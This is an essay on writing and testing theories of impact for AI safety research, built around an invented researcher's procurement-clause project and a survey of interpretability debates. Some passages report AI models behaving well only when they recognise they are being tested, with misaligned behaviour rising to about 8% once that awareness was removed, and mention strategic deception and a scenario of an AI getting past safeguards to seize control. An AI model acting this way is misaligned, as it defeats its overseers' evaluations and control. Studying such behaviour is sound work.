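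The same paper gives a reason to be early. It cites a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. The report is from 1984 and is about aircraft, so the figure may not apply to AI. But being early still matters for Ruth, because she would find it much harder to amend a signed contract than to influence a draft.

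### Estimating the chance of success

Ruth's chance of success is the product of the probabilities of her links, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier links have held. So she should ask how likely the ministry is to adopt the clause *if the procurement team has read her report in time*. Her estimates are guesses informed by a few conversations.

| Link | Ruth's estimate | If an official asks for the report first |
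|---|---|---|
| Ruth writes a legally sound clause | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The procurement team reads it in time | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The ministry adopts it | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The auditor enforces it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Misuse becomes less likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **All five** | **1.4%** | **4.2%** |

The first total is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.014, or 1.4%. A request from an official would triple it, because the team would be more likely to read a report that one of them had asked for, and that official might also argue for the clause inside the ministry. Perfecting the legal drafting would raise the first link from 0.7 to 1, but the total only to 2%. Ruth should probably spend less time on the wording and more on finding an official who wants the report.

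Whether 1.4% is good enough depends on what success would be worth and whether it would have happened anyway:

> expected impact = chance of success × value at stake × counterfactual share

Suppose Ruth gives a protected ministry a value of 100 units and thinks 60% of the benefit would depend on her (the counterfactual share). Her expected impact is 0.014 × 100 × 0.6 = 0.84 units. The units serve only to compare projects.

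The request from an official now looks slightly less valuable, because an official who wants a clause enough to ask for one might get it from someone else if Ruth were busy. If this lowers the counterfactual share to 40%, the result is 0.042 × 100 × 0.4 = 1.68 units, which is twice the original figure instead of three times.

Ruth also finds a mistake in her statement when she compares it with the table. She had named enforcement as the step most likely to fail, but in the table she has given it a 0.5 probability of success and adoption only 0.2. She realises that she had confused the step she knew least about with the step least likely to succeed. She corrects the statement, keeps the old version, and arranges to ask the ministry's lawyers what would make them reject a clause.

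The auditor interviews are still worth doing because they take little effort and could change her estimate a lot. If the auditors are confident that they can check the log, she might raise enforcement to 0.8 and the total to 2.2%. If they say they can't, enforcement might fall to 0.1 and the total to about 0.3%, and she would switch to working on audit capacity as planned.

### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

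In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this kind of calculation. His main example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which works out at about 2% overall. After Trump had passed the first four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

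Yudkowsky thinks such estimates go wrong in several ways. When people estimate the probability of a stage, they forget to assume that the earlier stages succeeded. Even those who remember do not revise their beliefs enough, since a candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. The estimates may also leave out other routes to the same result. Finally, people are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, so a sceptic can make almost anything look impossible by listing more stages.

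Ruth could easily make this last mistake. Suppose she divides "The ministry adopts it" into approval by the lawyers, the finance team, the head of procurement and the minister's office, and cautiously gives each a 50% chance. Her estimate for adoption falls from 20% to about 6%, and for the whole chain from 1.4% to about 0.4%, although she has learned nothing new about the ministry.

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, was to work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had used conditional probabilities and could see no serious alternative route. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add stages. He conceded that it is hard to imagine what one would believe after a series of surprises, and that he had given too much weight to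 the "other" categories in his first version.

Kaufman also defended the method in general, pointing out that businesses use it to estimate how many people will complete each step towards a purchase. He thinks this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. The business example helps his case only a little, because a business can measure how many visitors reached each step last month, whereas Ruth has never seen a ministry consider one of her clauses. A comment on Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used such breakdowns all the time. That is an anecdote, but it comes from a setting where people could check the forecasts.

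Conditional probabilities may not remove the bias altogether. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, claims that staged estimates are systematically too low even when they are conditional, though its author is only 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct. Researchers judging their own projects also have a bias in the other direction, because they usually want the project to pass and may set the probability of every link too high.

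Parallel paths are easier to correct for. Suppose the supplier might build two-person approval and a log into its standard product, which would give the ministry the same protection without a clause. The original route has a 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.056 probability of getting the protection into the ministry's system. Ruth gives the supplier route a probability of 0.1. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.944 × 0.90), or about 0.15. Either way, an auditor still has to check the log and officials still have to be deterred, so the overall probability is 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 4%. The routes are not fully independent, because a supplier is more likely to add a feature that a ministry has asked for.

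The objection is a good reason to distrust the 1.4% as a forecast. It is a much weaker reason to distrust Ruth's comparison of the links, which is how she found that getting an official to ask matters more than polishing the text. She can compare whole projects reliably only if she breaks them down in equal detail, because any bias grows with each link. The same project will tend to look better when divided into three broad links than into eight narrow ones.

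### Four projects

Ruth has four ideas for the coming months. She wants to write the clause report. Friends in the field would like her to forecast when AI systems will be able to run a surveillance operation without human analysts. She feels she should know the academic literature on concentration of power better, and has considered reviewing it thoroughly. Several colleagues are urging her to reply to a well-known columnist who has just called fears of AI surveillance "hysteria".

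| Project | Link and next actor | Story | Deadline | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause report | Gives the procurement team a clause to adopt | Specific | Draft in March, terms settled in June | Do it |
| Timelines forecast | None; other researchers act next | Possible but long | No decision in the statement waits for it | Leave it |
| Literature review | Could improve the drafting; Ruth acts next | Ends with Ruth knowing more | Would take up the time before March | Cut it to two weeks |
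| Reply to the columnist | None; "readers" act next | Nobody at the ministry appears in it | Urgent, but tied to no decision | Leave it |

The forecast is the hardest project to turn down because it could be good work. Ruth can imagine a colleague reading it, dropping a slow project and drafting a clause for another ministry in time. But her ministry will settle its terms in June 2027 regardless of the forecast, and none of her links involves other researchers. The counterfactual share might also be small, since others already publish AI forecasts. To justify the project, she would need a different statement that names a particular researcher or funder whose choice depends on the date.

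A test can change a project instead of ending it, as the literature review shows. Ruth had told herself that the review would help with every link. In the outsider test, her colleague matched it only to the first link and asked why she needed the whole literature to draft one clause. She could narrow the review to how other ministries have worded limits on who may use a surveillance system. Two weeks on that would improve the report and leave time for the March draft. Wider reading to prepare for another job would belong in a separate statement.

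The reply to the columnist feels like the most urgent of the four because the argument will be over in a week. But that deadline comes from the news, and no one who matters to her plan has to decide anything that week. She could be wrong, so she asks her two contacts in the procurement team whether the column has come up. Neither has heard of it. If the column had made the head of procurement start to doubt the need for a clause, the reply would have advanced the adoption link, though a one-page note to the ministry would probably still have been better than a public argument.

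### An earlier checklist

Hendrycks and Mazeika published a more formal set of questions in 2022. Their X-Risk Sheet, named after existential risk, has 15 questions that researchers answer about their own AI safety papers. Seven need written answers and eight have a box to tick. The first eight are about the work's long-term effect on advanced AI, the next six are about whether the work improves safety more than it improves AI's general abilities, and the last is for clarifications and uncertainties.

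Parts of the sheet resemble the tests above. Authors must say which hazards their work directly affects and describe a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. Other parts cover problems that Ruth's tests would miss. For example, authors tick a box if their approach strongly trades off against economic value, because companies under competitive pressure may then refuse to use it. They must also describe a way the work could hasten dangerous AI. However, they don't have to say who should act on the paper or by when, so they could complete the sheet without identifying a reader.

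The sheet also gives more credit to indirect work. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that accidents in complex systems rarely follow a single chain of causes, and that requiring a direct link from each project to a particular failure would exclude valuable research. The sheet therefore includes a question about diffuse effects, such as a better safety culture or cheaper safety features. Their argument is a fair criticism of the link test, which is poorly suited to work that makes many links slightly stronger. The drawback of the question is that researchers can claim almost any safety paper improves safety culture.

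The completed examples in the paper show that answering the questions can bring out awkward facts. In the sheet for *Jiminy Cricket*, a set of text-based games that measure whether AI agents behave morally, Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that the team made a widely used software library faster and so contributed slightly to general AI progress. In the sheet for a method of detecting unusual activity, they concede that such detectors could help entrench totalitarian regimes, then say, with little argument, that the benefits outweigh this risk. They co-wrote both of the papers they were assessing, which may explain why the objections never change their verdict.

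Some later papers adopted the sheet. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) contains a completed one, and *Representation Engineering* (2023), on reading and controlling what AI models represent internally, lists one among its appendices. The most recent example found is in *HarmBench* (February 2024), a framework for testing automated attacks on AI models and the models' ability to refuse harmful requests. Researchers may have stopped using the sheet since then.

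Some answers would help a critic more than others. *HarmBench* ties its contribution to a recognised defence against malicious use, and a reader could check whether developers adopted the tests. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* gives almost no uncertainties when answering the question about them. It states that the framework should help people who want to make AI safer, and that malicious people would gain essentially nothing from it because they already know its contents.

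## Whether research should be planned backward from its impact

Ruth chose her project by working backward from a contract that a ministry will settle in June 2027. Forum writers call this backchaining. Critics argue that beginners know too little to do it well, and that many important discoveries came from people who had no particular use in mind.

### Reasons to start from the impact

A researcher who doesn't work backward often picks a topic that seems important and then looks for something to study within it. In *Building a Theory of Change for Your Research*, Aird tells participants that relevance to an important problem is a great start for a project but not enough. A huge number of possible studies are relevant to AI safety, so researchers need another way to choose among them. Aird also thinks almost all research has far less impact than many of his participants could have. He gives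 no data for this, but if he is right, choosing a project carelessly wastes much of the impact a researcher could have had.

Working backward can also save a researcher from questions that are confusing because they are the wrong ones. Someone who wants to make AI safe might first try to settle what human values are. That could take a career, and a workable plan for safe AI may never need the answer. A researcher who starts with the plan will find out sooner which concepts it depends on.

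But if the plan is mistaken, working backward from it produces questions that fit together and don't matter. This risk is small for Ruth, because her plan depends on a contract, a log and some auditors she can telephone, and much greater for someone who works backward from a superintelligent AI that nobody has built.

*How (not) to choose a research project* describes a team that began by looking for the most important problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its first two ideas offered few ways to check the work against reality. One was a method for finding the "True Names" of concepts, which the team planned to test by having people apply it to toy concepts such as roundness. The team later concluded that such weak feedback would have made it very hard to keep the research moving towards anything useful.

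Backward planning is also easy to fake. A researcher who likes a friend's idea can write a chain leading from human extinction back to it, and on paper this looks the same as a real plan. But if a link fails, this researcher will look for another chain to the same project, whereas someone who really worked backward will consider changing the project. "A friend suggested it, and it might make safety researchers more productive" is a less impressive reason, but it doesn't claim more thought than the researcher put in.

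### Beginners and their readers

To plan backward, a researcher has to know which outcomes matter and who could bring them about. People in their first year or two of research often don't know this. They can instead treat their research as a product and the people they hope will read it as customers. Start-up founders expect most of their ideas to be bad, so they build a cheap version, show it to customers, and then change or drop the idea.

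A new researcher can do the same by writing down at least ten project ideas and asking someone more senior to pick the best few. Asking about a single idea tends to produce polite interest, while a list forces them to choose. The researcher then notices which question makes people curious, builds the project around it, and shows them a rough draft before spending months on the full one.

This approach addresses the problem that busy people rarely read work by unknown researchers, and it gives feedback within days. But the feedback only shows whether people want to read the work, not whether it will change anything that matters. Readers' interest is better evidence of impact when they have a decision to make, like the officials in Ruth's procurement team, than when they just enjoy the puzzle.

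The approach also assumes that the beginner can reach these readers. In *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research*, an independent researcher objects to the advice to "just do the work", because outsiders can't tell what work the field needs. People learn this through conferences, employers and unpublished research. The same researcher had a better experience in global health, where a partner organisation had clear views on how it would use the results. So the advice suits someone with experienced colleagues nearby much better than someone working alone.

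Another worry is that senior people could talk beginners who ask them what to work on out of good ideas. It is hard to say how often this happens, since nobody counts the good projects that beginners abandon. The worry is more serious in fields where senior people disagree.

### What 17 experts recommended

McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean chose them for their seniority and varied opinions and backgrounds, and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a historically influential AI safety organisation, was available. The sample therefore can't show what the whole field believed, and some experts may have changed their minds since.

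Interviewers asked which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, and what its theory of change was. The most popular answer, mechanistic interpretability, had six supporters and two opponents. Four people favoured black-box evaluations, which test an AI system through its outward behaviour, and four wanted more work to help governments and others govern AI. These numbers are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview.

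Experts can name different directions without contradicting each other, since several kinds of research could be useful at once. But some disagreed about particular links. Evan Hubinger argued that interpretability is the only way to rule out deception completely, because developers don't know how changes in training affect the chance of producing a deceptive model. Ajeya Cotra thought black-box evaluations might achieve up to 85% of what is necessary. She saw no comparable progress in interpretability and doubted there was time to wait for breakthroughs.

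A beginner who adopts Hubinger's theory of impact also adopts his side of this dispute, perhaps without knowing there is one. A sensible precaution is to ask an expert who rejects the theory which link they doubt, and mark that link as a weak assumption in the statement. Beginners who can't explain why Cotra would disagree don't yet understand the theory they have adopted. They may still have good reason to join Hubinger's side, since they could learn a lot from an experienced supervisor even if the theory turns out to be wrong, but the statement should present this as a career capital argument.

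The experts also disagreed about whether such statements are worth the effort. A few objected to McLean's project because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of impact. Four thought people in AI safety think too little for themselves, and some of them criticised the field's deference to a small group of leaders.

### A team that changed direction

An expert's theory can also change after a beginner has adopted it. In McLean's interviews, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, put the field in the "big if true" category. Nanda later announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that the team had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would work more directly on problems that must be solved for a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI). By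 then, according to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

One reason for the change was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The team spent much of 2024 improving these tools, and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed the model's activity. The scores went up, but nobody knew what better scores would make possible. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of that year.

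The team learned more once it tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that researchers had not thought of, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Nanda's team now applies three filters to possible projects. The problem must be on the critical path to AGI going well, interpretability researchers must be unusually well suited to it, and the team must be able to study it on existing models. Each project also needs a "North Star", an intermediate goal that matters for safety, and a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures progress toward that goal.

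*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* illustrates this with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about a test with its activity on a prompt about a real user, and subtracted the difference. With the difference removed, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model.

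A proxy task is useful only if success at it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the North Star. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly chosen test and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how they might succeed at the proxy without making progress towards the North Star.

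The requirements depend on the kind of project:

| | Focused project | Exploratory project |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A theory of change | A setting likely to produce useful findings, such as worrying behaviour in a real model |
| What guides decisions | The proxy task | Curiosity |
| When the proxy task appears | At the start | At the end, to check the findings |
| When to reconsider | The proxy no longer tracks the North Star | The set period, ideally two weeks, ends without a proxy task |

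The team's account strongly supports testing assumptions, but gives weaker support for planning backward. The team already had a theory of impact for sparse autoencoders, which was that they might make a model's activity readable and so make many other things in interpretability easier. But it lacked a task that could show the theory failing. The Anthropic example is also ambiguous, because that work began when researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was talking to real users, and it became a prime example of directed research only afterwards.

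In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues call for a similar change across the field. They would judge interpretability research by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field, which comes close to asking who must act on each result. Other researchers objected to the DeepMind team's new direction. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argued that full understanding is still worth pursuing, partly because it would make it much easier to work out what is really going on inside a model, and that the field has made plenty of progress towards it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the new standards favour whatever beats simpler methods on a metric, even if nobody understands the model any better.

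*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* raises the opposite problem, that researchers taking the pragmatic approach may not plan backward far enough. Its author can see how full understanding might one day guarantee that an AI system reports its beliefs honestly, but can't see a comparable plan behind the pragmatic work. A project can have an excellent proxy task and a sensible North Star even if no one has explained how achieving that goal would prevent a catastrophe.

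### Discoveries nobody planned

The broadest objection to backward planning comes from the history of science. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thinks it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and suggests imagining Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before coming up with their theories. Richard Ngo took a similar view when McLean asked him in an interview for a theory of change for good basic research. Ngo replied that he could make one up but mostly tried not to, since "it's almost axiomatic that understanding things helps".

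*Efficiency, Fat Ideas, and False Negatives* gives two examples from biology. Curiosity about the venom of the Gila monster eventually led to the GLP-1 drugs now used for diabetes and obesity, and research on yogurt cultures led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. These cases are a problem for Aird's test, because a proposal to study lizard venom out of curiosity would probably have failed it for the same reason as the worm study.

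In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal, so people who only take steps that seem to bring them closer will miss them. In a maze, for example, someone who always moves towards the exit can get stuck against a wall if the only open path first leads away from the exit.

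These arguments show that strict backward planning would have rejected some very valuable research, but not how often curiosity leads to something useful, because people rarely tell the stories of the venom studies that led nowhere. A funder with hundreds of projects can accept many failures in exchange for a few discoveries, but one researcher may complete only a few dozen projects in a career. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years also has less time for an unexpected use to emerge. Unexpected uses can also be harmful, as when curiosity about how minds work helped create the technology that AI safety researchers now worry about.

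The value of planning backward also depends on how easily an idea can be tested. *Efficiency, Fat Ideas, and False Negatives* points out that an idea can be worth trying without a clear path to a use if it is easy enough to test. A researcher who studies language models can sometimes test a hunch in an afternoon, which may be quicker than writing out a chain of links. Ruth can't test a ministry contract that way, so she has more to gain from planning.

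### Combining the two

Few people in this dispute want only one kind of research. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both Nanda and Gao, argues that each side gets something important right and also misses something. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that undirected work might produce the most important insights, and says that members of the DeepMind team disagree about how much of it to do. The team thinks some of the field should do such work, but expects too many people to choose it because they enjoy it. It finds the actual balance hard to judge.

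The two-week limit is its main way of combining the approaches. Suppose one exploratory idea in ten is worth pursuing and two weeks are enough to recognise it. A researcher could then try ten ideas in 20 weeks, whereas spending six months on each would take five years. After the two weeks, the researcher should ideally talk to someone outside the project. If they want to continue without a proxy task, they should set a second limit and not extend that one.

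Two weeks may be too short for some discoveries. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, prefers to follow its curiosity and use objective tasks mainly as a final check. One project Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what an AI model's "Assistant" character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two before they found a pattern in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to the character. Under the DeepMind rule, they might have stopped before finding it. But DeepMind's researchers think Lindsey's team can work with looser rules because it has excellent judgement and is among the first to study new models, where there is more to find. They doubt that many of their readers have these advantages.

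Aird suggests in his workshop that it is often best to mix approaches, and probably often best to move over time from backward planning, foreseeable benefits and other people's questions towards curiosity and one's own questions. The DeepMind team has a similar view. It thinks exploration takes more judgement than focused work, and it often advises early-stage researchers to choose a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days, and then decide whether to keep it.

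This seems to conflict with the argument that beginners know too little to plan backward, but the two are compatible if beginners join someone else's plan and check its links as they learn. The risk is that after years of answering other people's questions, they will stop asking their own. None of these writers offers evidence on how common that is, so researchers who already have their own question might reserve some time for it from the start.

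The right mix also depends on the work. Ruth plans the clause report backward because she has a contract date to meet, but she sets aside one week in November to read old government contracts with no link in mind. On the Friday she will tell a colleague what she has found, and if neither of them can think of a way to check whether it matters, she will go back to the report. Even if the week produces nothing, it may have been a reasonable bet, and she should remember that when she later rates her projects by their impact.

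## What researchers' published statements contain

Ruth and her statement are invented, and real statements are looser. People in AI safety posted the five below between 2022 and 2026. All five writers explain why their work matters, but none names a result that would make them stop.

- An organiser of AI safety groups in Australia wrote a quick account of their current projects in about 2022.
- Katja Grace (2022) explained in a March blog post why she worked at AI Impacts, a small research group that publishes answers to questions about the future of AI.
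- An independent alignment researcher who was looking for funding posted a research agenda and threat model in about May 2023.
- Someone deciding what kind of safety research to do posted a short chain of reasoning on LessWrong in about 2025 and asked for criticism.
- Seth Herd modelled the brain for about 23 years before moving to alignment. Seth Herd's LessWrong profile introduces his work, and he posted a longer summary of it in June 2026.

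Five documents can't show what researchers in general write, or whether writing them changed anyone's choices. They come from people willing to explain themselves in public, some of whom had a reason to sound convincing, since Grace was recruiting and the independent researcher needed money.

On the web page *AI Stance*, a machine learning researcher urges colleagues to write down and post online their reasons for doing research and the good and bad effects it might have. The page is marked as under construction and does not yet state the researcher's own position, which they aimed to add by 14 January 2026. The researcher also acknowledges that not everyone is in a position to share such opinions publicly.

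### From the work to the people who would use it

The independent researcher's agenda has the most detailed threat model of the five and the weakest chain. In that model, an AI system far smarter than any human gets past its safeguards and takes control of the world, which could begin within 18 months and will probably happen within ten years. To show how unprepared people are, the researcher imagines that an AI developer receives a box with a USB port. The developer has one week to insert a solution to alignment and press a button, which makes the box produce a superhuman AI that runs on that solution. The researcher thinks humanity would probably not survive the week, mainly because nobody has an adequate answer to two problems: how to steer an AI system's thinking at all, and what values to give it.

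The researcher's theory of change is that working on these two problems will make one or both "more-solved", which only restates the hope that the research will succeed. The agenda includes a table of 19 companies, governments and research groups, with a guess at how likely each is to cause a catastrophe, and the researcher mentions being in touch with people at OpenAI. These details could help explain how a solution would have an impact, but the researcher never says which of these organisations would use one or why.

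The organiser's theory of impact depends on other people's careers. Monthly events in Sydney, online events every few weeks, a course and a fellowship are meant to bring people into AI safety and keep them there until some can contribute. The organiser notes that the events take up far less time than people need to learn the field, and thinks the fellowship could be among the most valuable projects because it gives them that time. But the organiser has no good answer to what kind of community could solve the alignment problem, which makes it hard to know whom to recruit.

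The organiser also argues that people should write such accounts quickly, because most of the value comes from writing one at all. The post is reasonable evidence for this, since it revealed both the shortage of time and the unanswered question with little polish, although the organiser may have known about them beforehand.

Grace goes further in connecting her research to decisions. She thinks an extra person with general skills can usually do more good by improving everyone's understanding of AI risk than by trying to reduce the risk directly. She supports this with questions whose answers would change what people should do, such as when advanced AI will arrive. If it is five years away, people should plan what particular decision-makers ought to do and start talking to them. If it is 20 years away, there is time for slower alignment research and for building relationships with institutions.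 If it is a century away, improving society's general ability to respond to new technologies makes more sense.

She also knows that philanthropists and people with influence over policy, including Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, were already asking for help in assessing the situation. She doesn't explain how a finding gets from the AI Impacts website into one of their decisions. That could be a serious gap, because AI Impacts puts its effort into public pages that anyone can check, rather than private advice to the few people who asked.

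Grace also defends research that isn't tied to a specific decision. She compares AI risk to an unknown danger at the end of a dark corridor. Even if someone proved that the best plan was the same whether the danger was a dragon or a cliff, she would still pay a lot for some light, because seeing improves many small choices that nobody can list beforehand. This is a good argument for some research with no identified user. But it would justify almost any research that improves understanding, so it gives her little help in choosing among the roughly 100 projects on AI Impacts' list.

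The LessWrong writer reasons that one of the major AI companies will build artificial general intelligence, so safety research is useful only if it reaches people there. Companies can use the research by choice or because governments force them to. The writer concludes that the best options are to do research that staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic find helpful, to work with an organisation like METR, which tests AI systems for those companies, or to answer questions that policymakers have asked.

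This is the only chain of the five that rules out much. It would exclude the independent researcher's agenda until somebody at a company wanted the result. But another forum user pointed out in reply that a company's interest is not enough. A project that a company is 90% likely to use is worth little if it has almost no chance of reducing existential risk, and one with a 30% chance of being used could be much better if it would work. The same distinction applies in Ruth's calculation, between the ministry adopting a clause and the clause preventing misuse.

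Herd wants to predict what the first AI capable of taking over will look like, in enough detail to show how attempts to align it might fail. He hopes to spread these predictions through writing and discussion, so that people have already thought about the right problems when they have to solve them in a hurry. In his profile, he suggests this could matter because alignment may be hard enough that companies get it wrong on their own, but easy enough that some advance work by outsiders could change the outcome. The companies' alignment teams would have to act on his predictions, but he does not say which team would do what differently after reading them.

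### What the writers are unsure about

All five admit some uncertainty. Two of them disagree about what kind of system the first takeover-capable AI will be, and a conflict like this gives readers a good question to research. In his summary, Herd gave a 50% to 90% chance that it will be a language model with added abilities, such as lasting memory and better planning. The LessWrong writer expects it to come from a massive training run in which the system learns by playing against itself, not from a language model with extra software around it. If the LessWrong writer is right, much of Herd's work will be about the wrong kind of system, although Herd thinks some of it would carry over.

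Some researchers argue that their work would be valuable even if they were wrong. Grace points out that many capable people are devoting themselves to AI risk, so showing that the risk is small would free them to work on real problems. This is a second route to impact, in which different readers would use the work to make a different decision. The independent researcher claims more broadly that the research would still help if the threat model were wrong in one or more important ways. The researcher argues that the work would still be worth doing quickly if AI progress were slower, and that it might help to align a new kind of AI if one replaced neural networks. But a researcher whose plan would hold up under any change in its assumptions has no reason to watch for those changes.

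The most useful admissions are about specific mistakes. Herd wrote in his summary that in 2023 he had expected early attempts to build agents out of language models to become useful quickly, and that he had been largely wrong about the speed and order of events. The organiser suspects that a bias explains much of their own motivation for writing forum posts. Most posts reach only a few people, few of those have a decision to make about the subject, and readers forget most of what they read. This criticism of a link is more searching than any in the longer statements, and it applies to Herd's plan too, because he relies on writing to spread his predictions.

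Publishing a statement can also bring criticism that the writer would not have thought of. On LessWrong, one person replied that the heads of AI companies probably have enough private doubts to adopt an effective alignment method, and guessed that it would be easy to reach a 60% chance of this, which would leave almost all the difficulty in finding a method. The writer had doubted that companies would search the literature for outsiders' techniques. In a later comment, someone who appears to be the writer reports a change of mind after a conference in London, and now thinks companies might use outside work if it solves an important problem and the researcher finds a way to tell them about it.

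That writer was lucky to get an answer. An archived copy of the organiser's post shows no comments, and the list of posts in Herd's profile shows none for Herd's summary. Someone who wants criticism may do better to ask a particular person for it.

### What is usually there and what is missing

| Writer | Claimed chain | Who must act | Main assumption admitted | Closest thing to a stopping condition |
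|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser, about 2022 | Events and courses enlarge the field, and some newcomers help solve alignment | Newcomers, and later other organisers | Broad outreach finds people who can contribute | Would hand over once a programme works |
| Grace, March 2022 | Better answers about AI redirect time and money to better uses | Funders and people with influence over policy | One more person adds more to understanding than to intervening | Invites readers to argue that she should do something else |
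| Independent researcher, about May 2023 | Research makes two problems "more-solved", which helps prevent extinction | Nobody named in the chain | The threat model could be wrong | None |
| LessWrong writer, about 2025 | Companies use helpful research, so the AI they build is safer | Company staff, evaluators and governments | A major company will build the first such AI | None |
| Herd, June 2026 | Predictions spread, so alignment work targets the right failures | Alignment researchers and developers | The first dangerous AI will be an extended language model | Holds back from building such systems without more criticism |

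All the writers describe their activities, the harm they want to prevent and at least one assumption. They say much less about the steps between their work and preventing that harm. Only Grace and the LessWrong writer identify particular people or organisations that might use the results. Nobody gives a date by which a reader has to act, or a date for reviewing the statement. Two writers put numbers on what AI will be like or where it will come from, but no writer estimates the chance that anyone will use their work.

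The missing stopping conditions are less surprising given that the four guides to writing a statement didn't ask for them. Researchers may also leave these conditions out because stating publicly what would prove their project a failure gives funders and rivals something to hold against them, and gains them nothing with most readers.

Some of the writers come close. The organiser plans to try different events until turnout is reliable, which is observable, but gives no number. Herd writes in his profile that he has not started helping to build the kind of AI agent he thinks might be safest, because too few people have examined his ideas carefully for him to know whether they are wishful thinking. This is a sensible condition for starting, because building such agents could speed up dangerous AI if he is wrong.

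Herd also reported in June 2026 that he had cut back his work on the politics of AI because specialists had begun to cover it. He could have set a rule for this beforehand, such as leaving a subject once three specialists were working on it full-time. Similarly, Grace could have decided that if, after a year, none of the funders asking for help could name a choice that AI Impacts had changed, she would switch from public pages to advising them directly.

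Herd's later posts are a small check on whether a statement predicts what someone does next. His summary ended with six kinds of future work in rough order of priority. His profile lists 11 further posts up to 10 September 2026. Five of them belong to a series on AI systems that keep learning after training, which was fifth on his list. He had promised the series within a month, and it began a week later. Judging by their titles, none of the other six appears to be one of the short pieces on bias in AI safety that he had put second. The series probably came first because he wrote it with other people and it was nearly finished. Still, the one item with a deadline was a better guide to his next three months than the order of his list.

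### Forethought's hire to turn papers into action

Macrostrategy researchers have more reason than most to write out the chain from their work to a better future, because theirs is unusually long, but they seem to publish personal statements rarely. The closest recent material comes from Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. In autumn 2025 several of its staff publicly described working there. They discussed which questions mattered and how much freedom they had, but none set out a full chain from a paper to a better future. One researcher, who had joined six weeks earlier, wrote that the work was plausibly important but sometimes felt like writing documents "with unclear prospects of getting anywhere". This researcher missed the quicker feedback of earlier empirical work.

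Forethought's *Careers* page describes the organisation's path to impact in two steps, "researching what to do and encouraging people to act". The first step produces results, and the second depends on other people changing what they do. According to Forethought's *About us*, the organisation shares its results with think tanks, companies, policymakers and the general public, who would each need a different reason to act.

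In the 2025 discussion, a member of staff said that Stefan Torges had recently joined to help make sure papers led to action, for instance by persuading AI companies to introduce safeguards and by developing policy ideas. Forethought has studied how a small group might use AI to carry out a coup, but even an excellent paper on this could leave every company's rules about who can give orders to its most capable systems unchanged. Somebody has to find out who at the company makes that decision, what they are worried about and which safeguard they would accept. Ruth does this herself when she meets the procurement team, but it takes time she could spend on research.

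Forethought's 2025 job advertisement, *(Senior) Research Fellow*, described an "impact team" that would try to change AI companies' policies, influence governments' policies and help set up new organisations, without distracting researchers much from their work. Forethought's *Expression of interest* page also mentions fellowships and other community-building as a possible route to impact. That route may suit Stefan Torges best. Forethought's *Stefan Torges* profile says that he previously oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants and launched or expanded several research fellowships, which seems more relevant to finding founders than to negotiating with companies.

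The arrangement gives Forethought's researchers support that people working alone usually lack. 80,000 Hours advises against independent macrostrategy research in most cases, partly because researchers without an institution get less feedback. But if a specialist is responsible for action, researchers may stop asking who will use their papers. The specialist may also hear about a paper too late to improve it. Ruth could fit her report to the officials' needs only because she spoke to them before writing it. Torges could probably help most by telling researchers, before they choose a question, what companies are undecided about.

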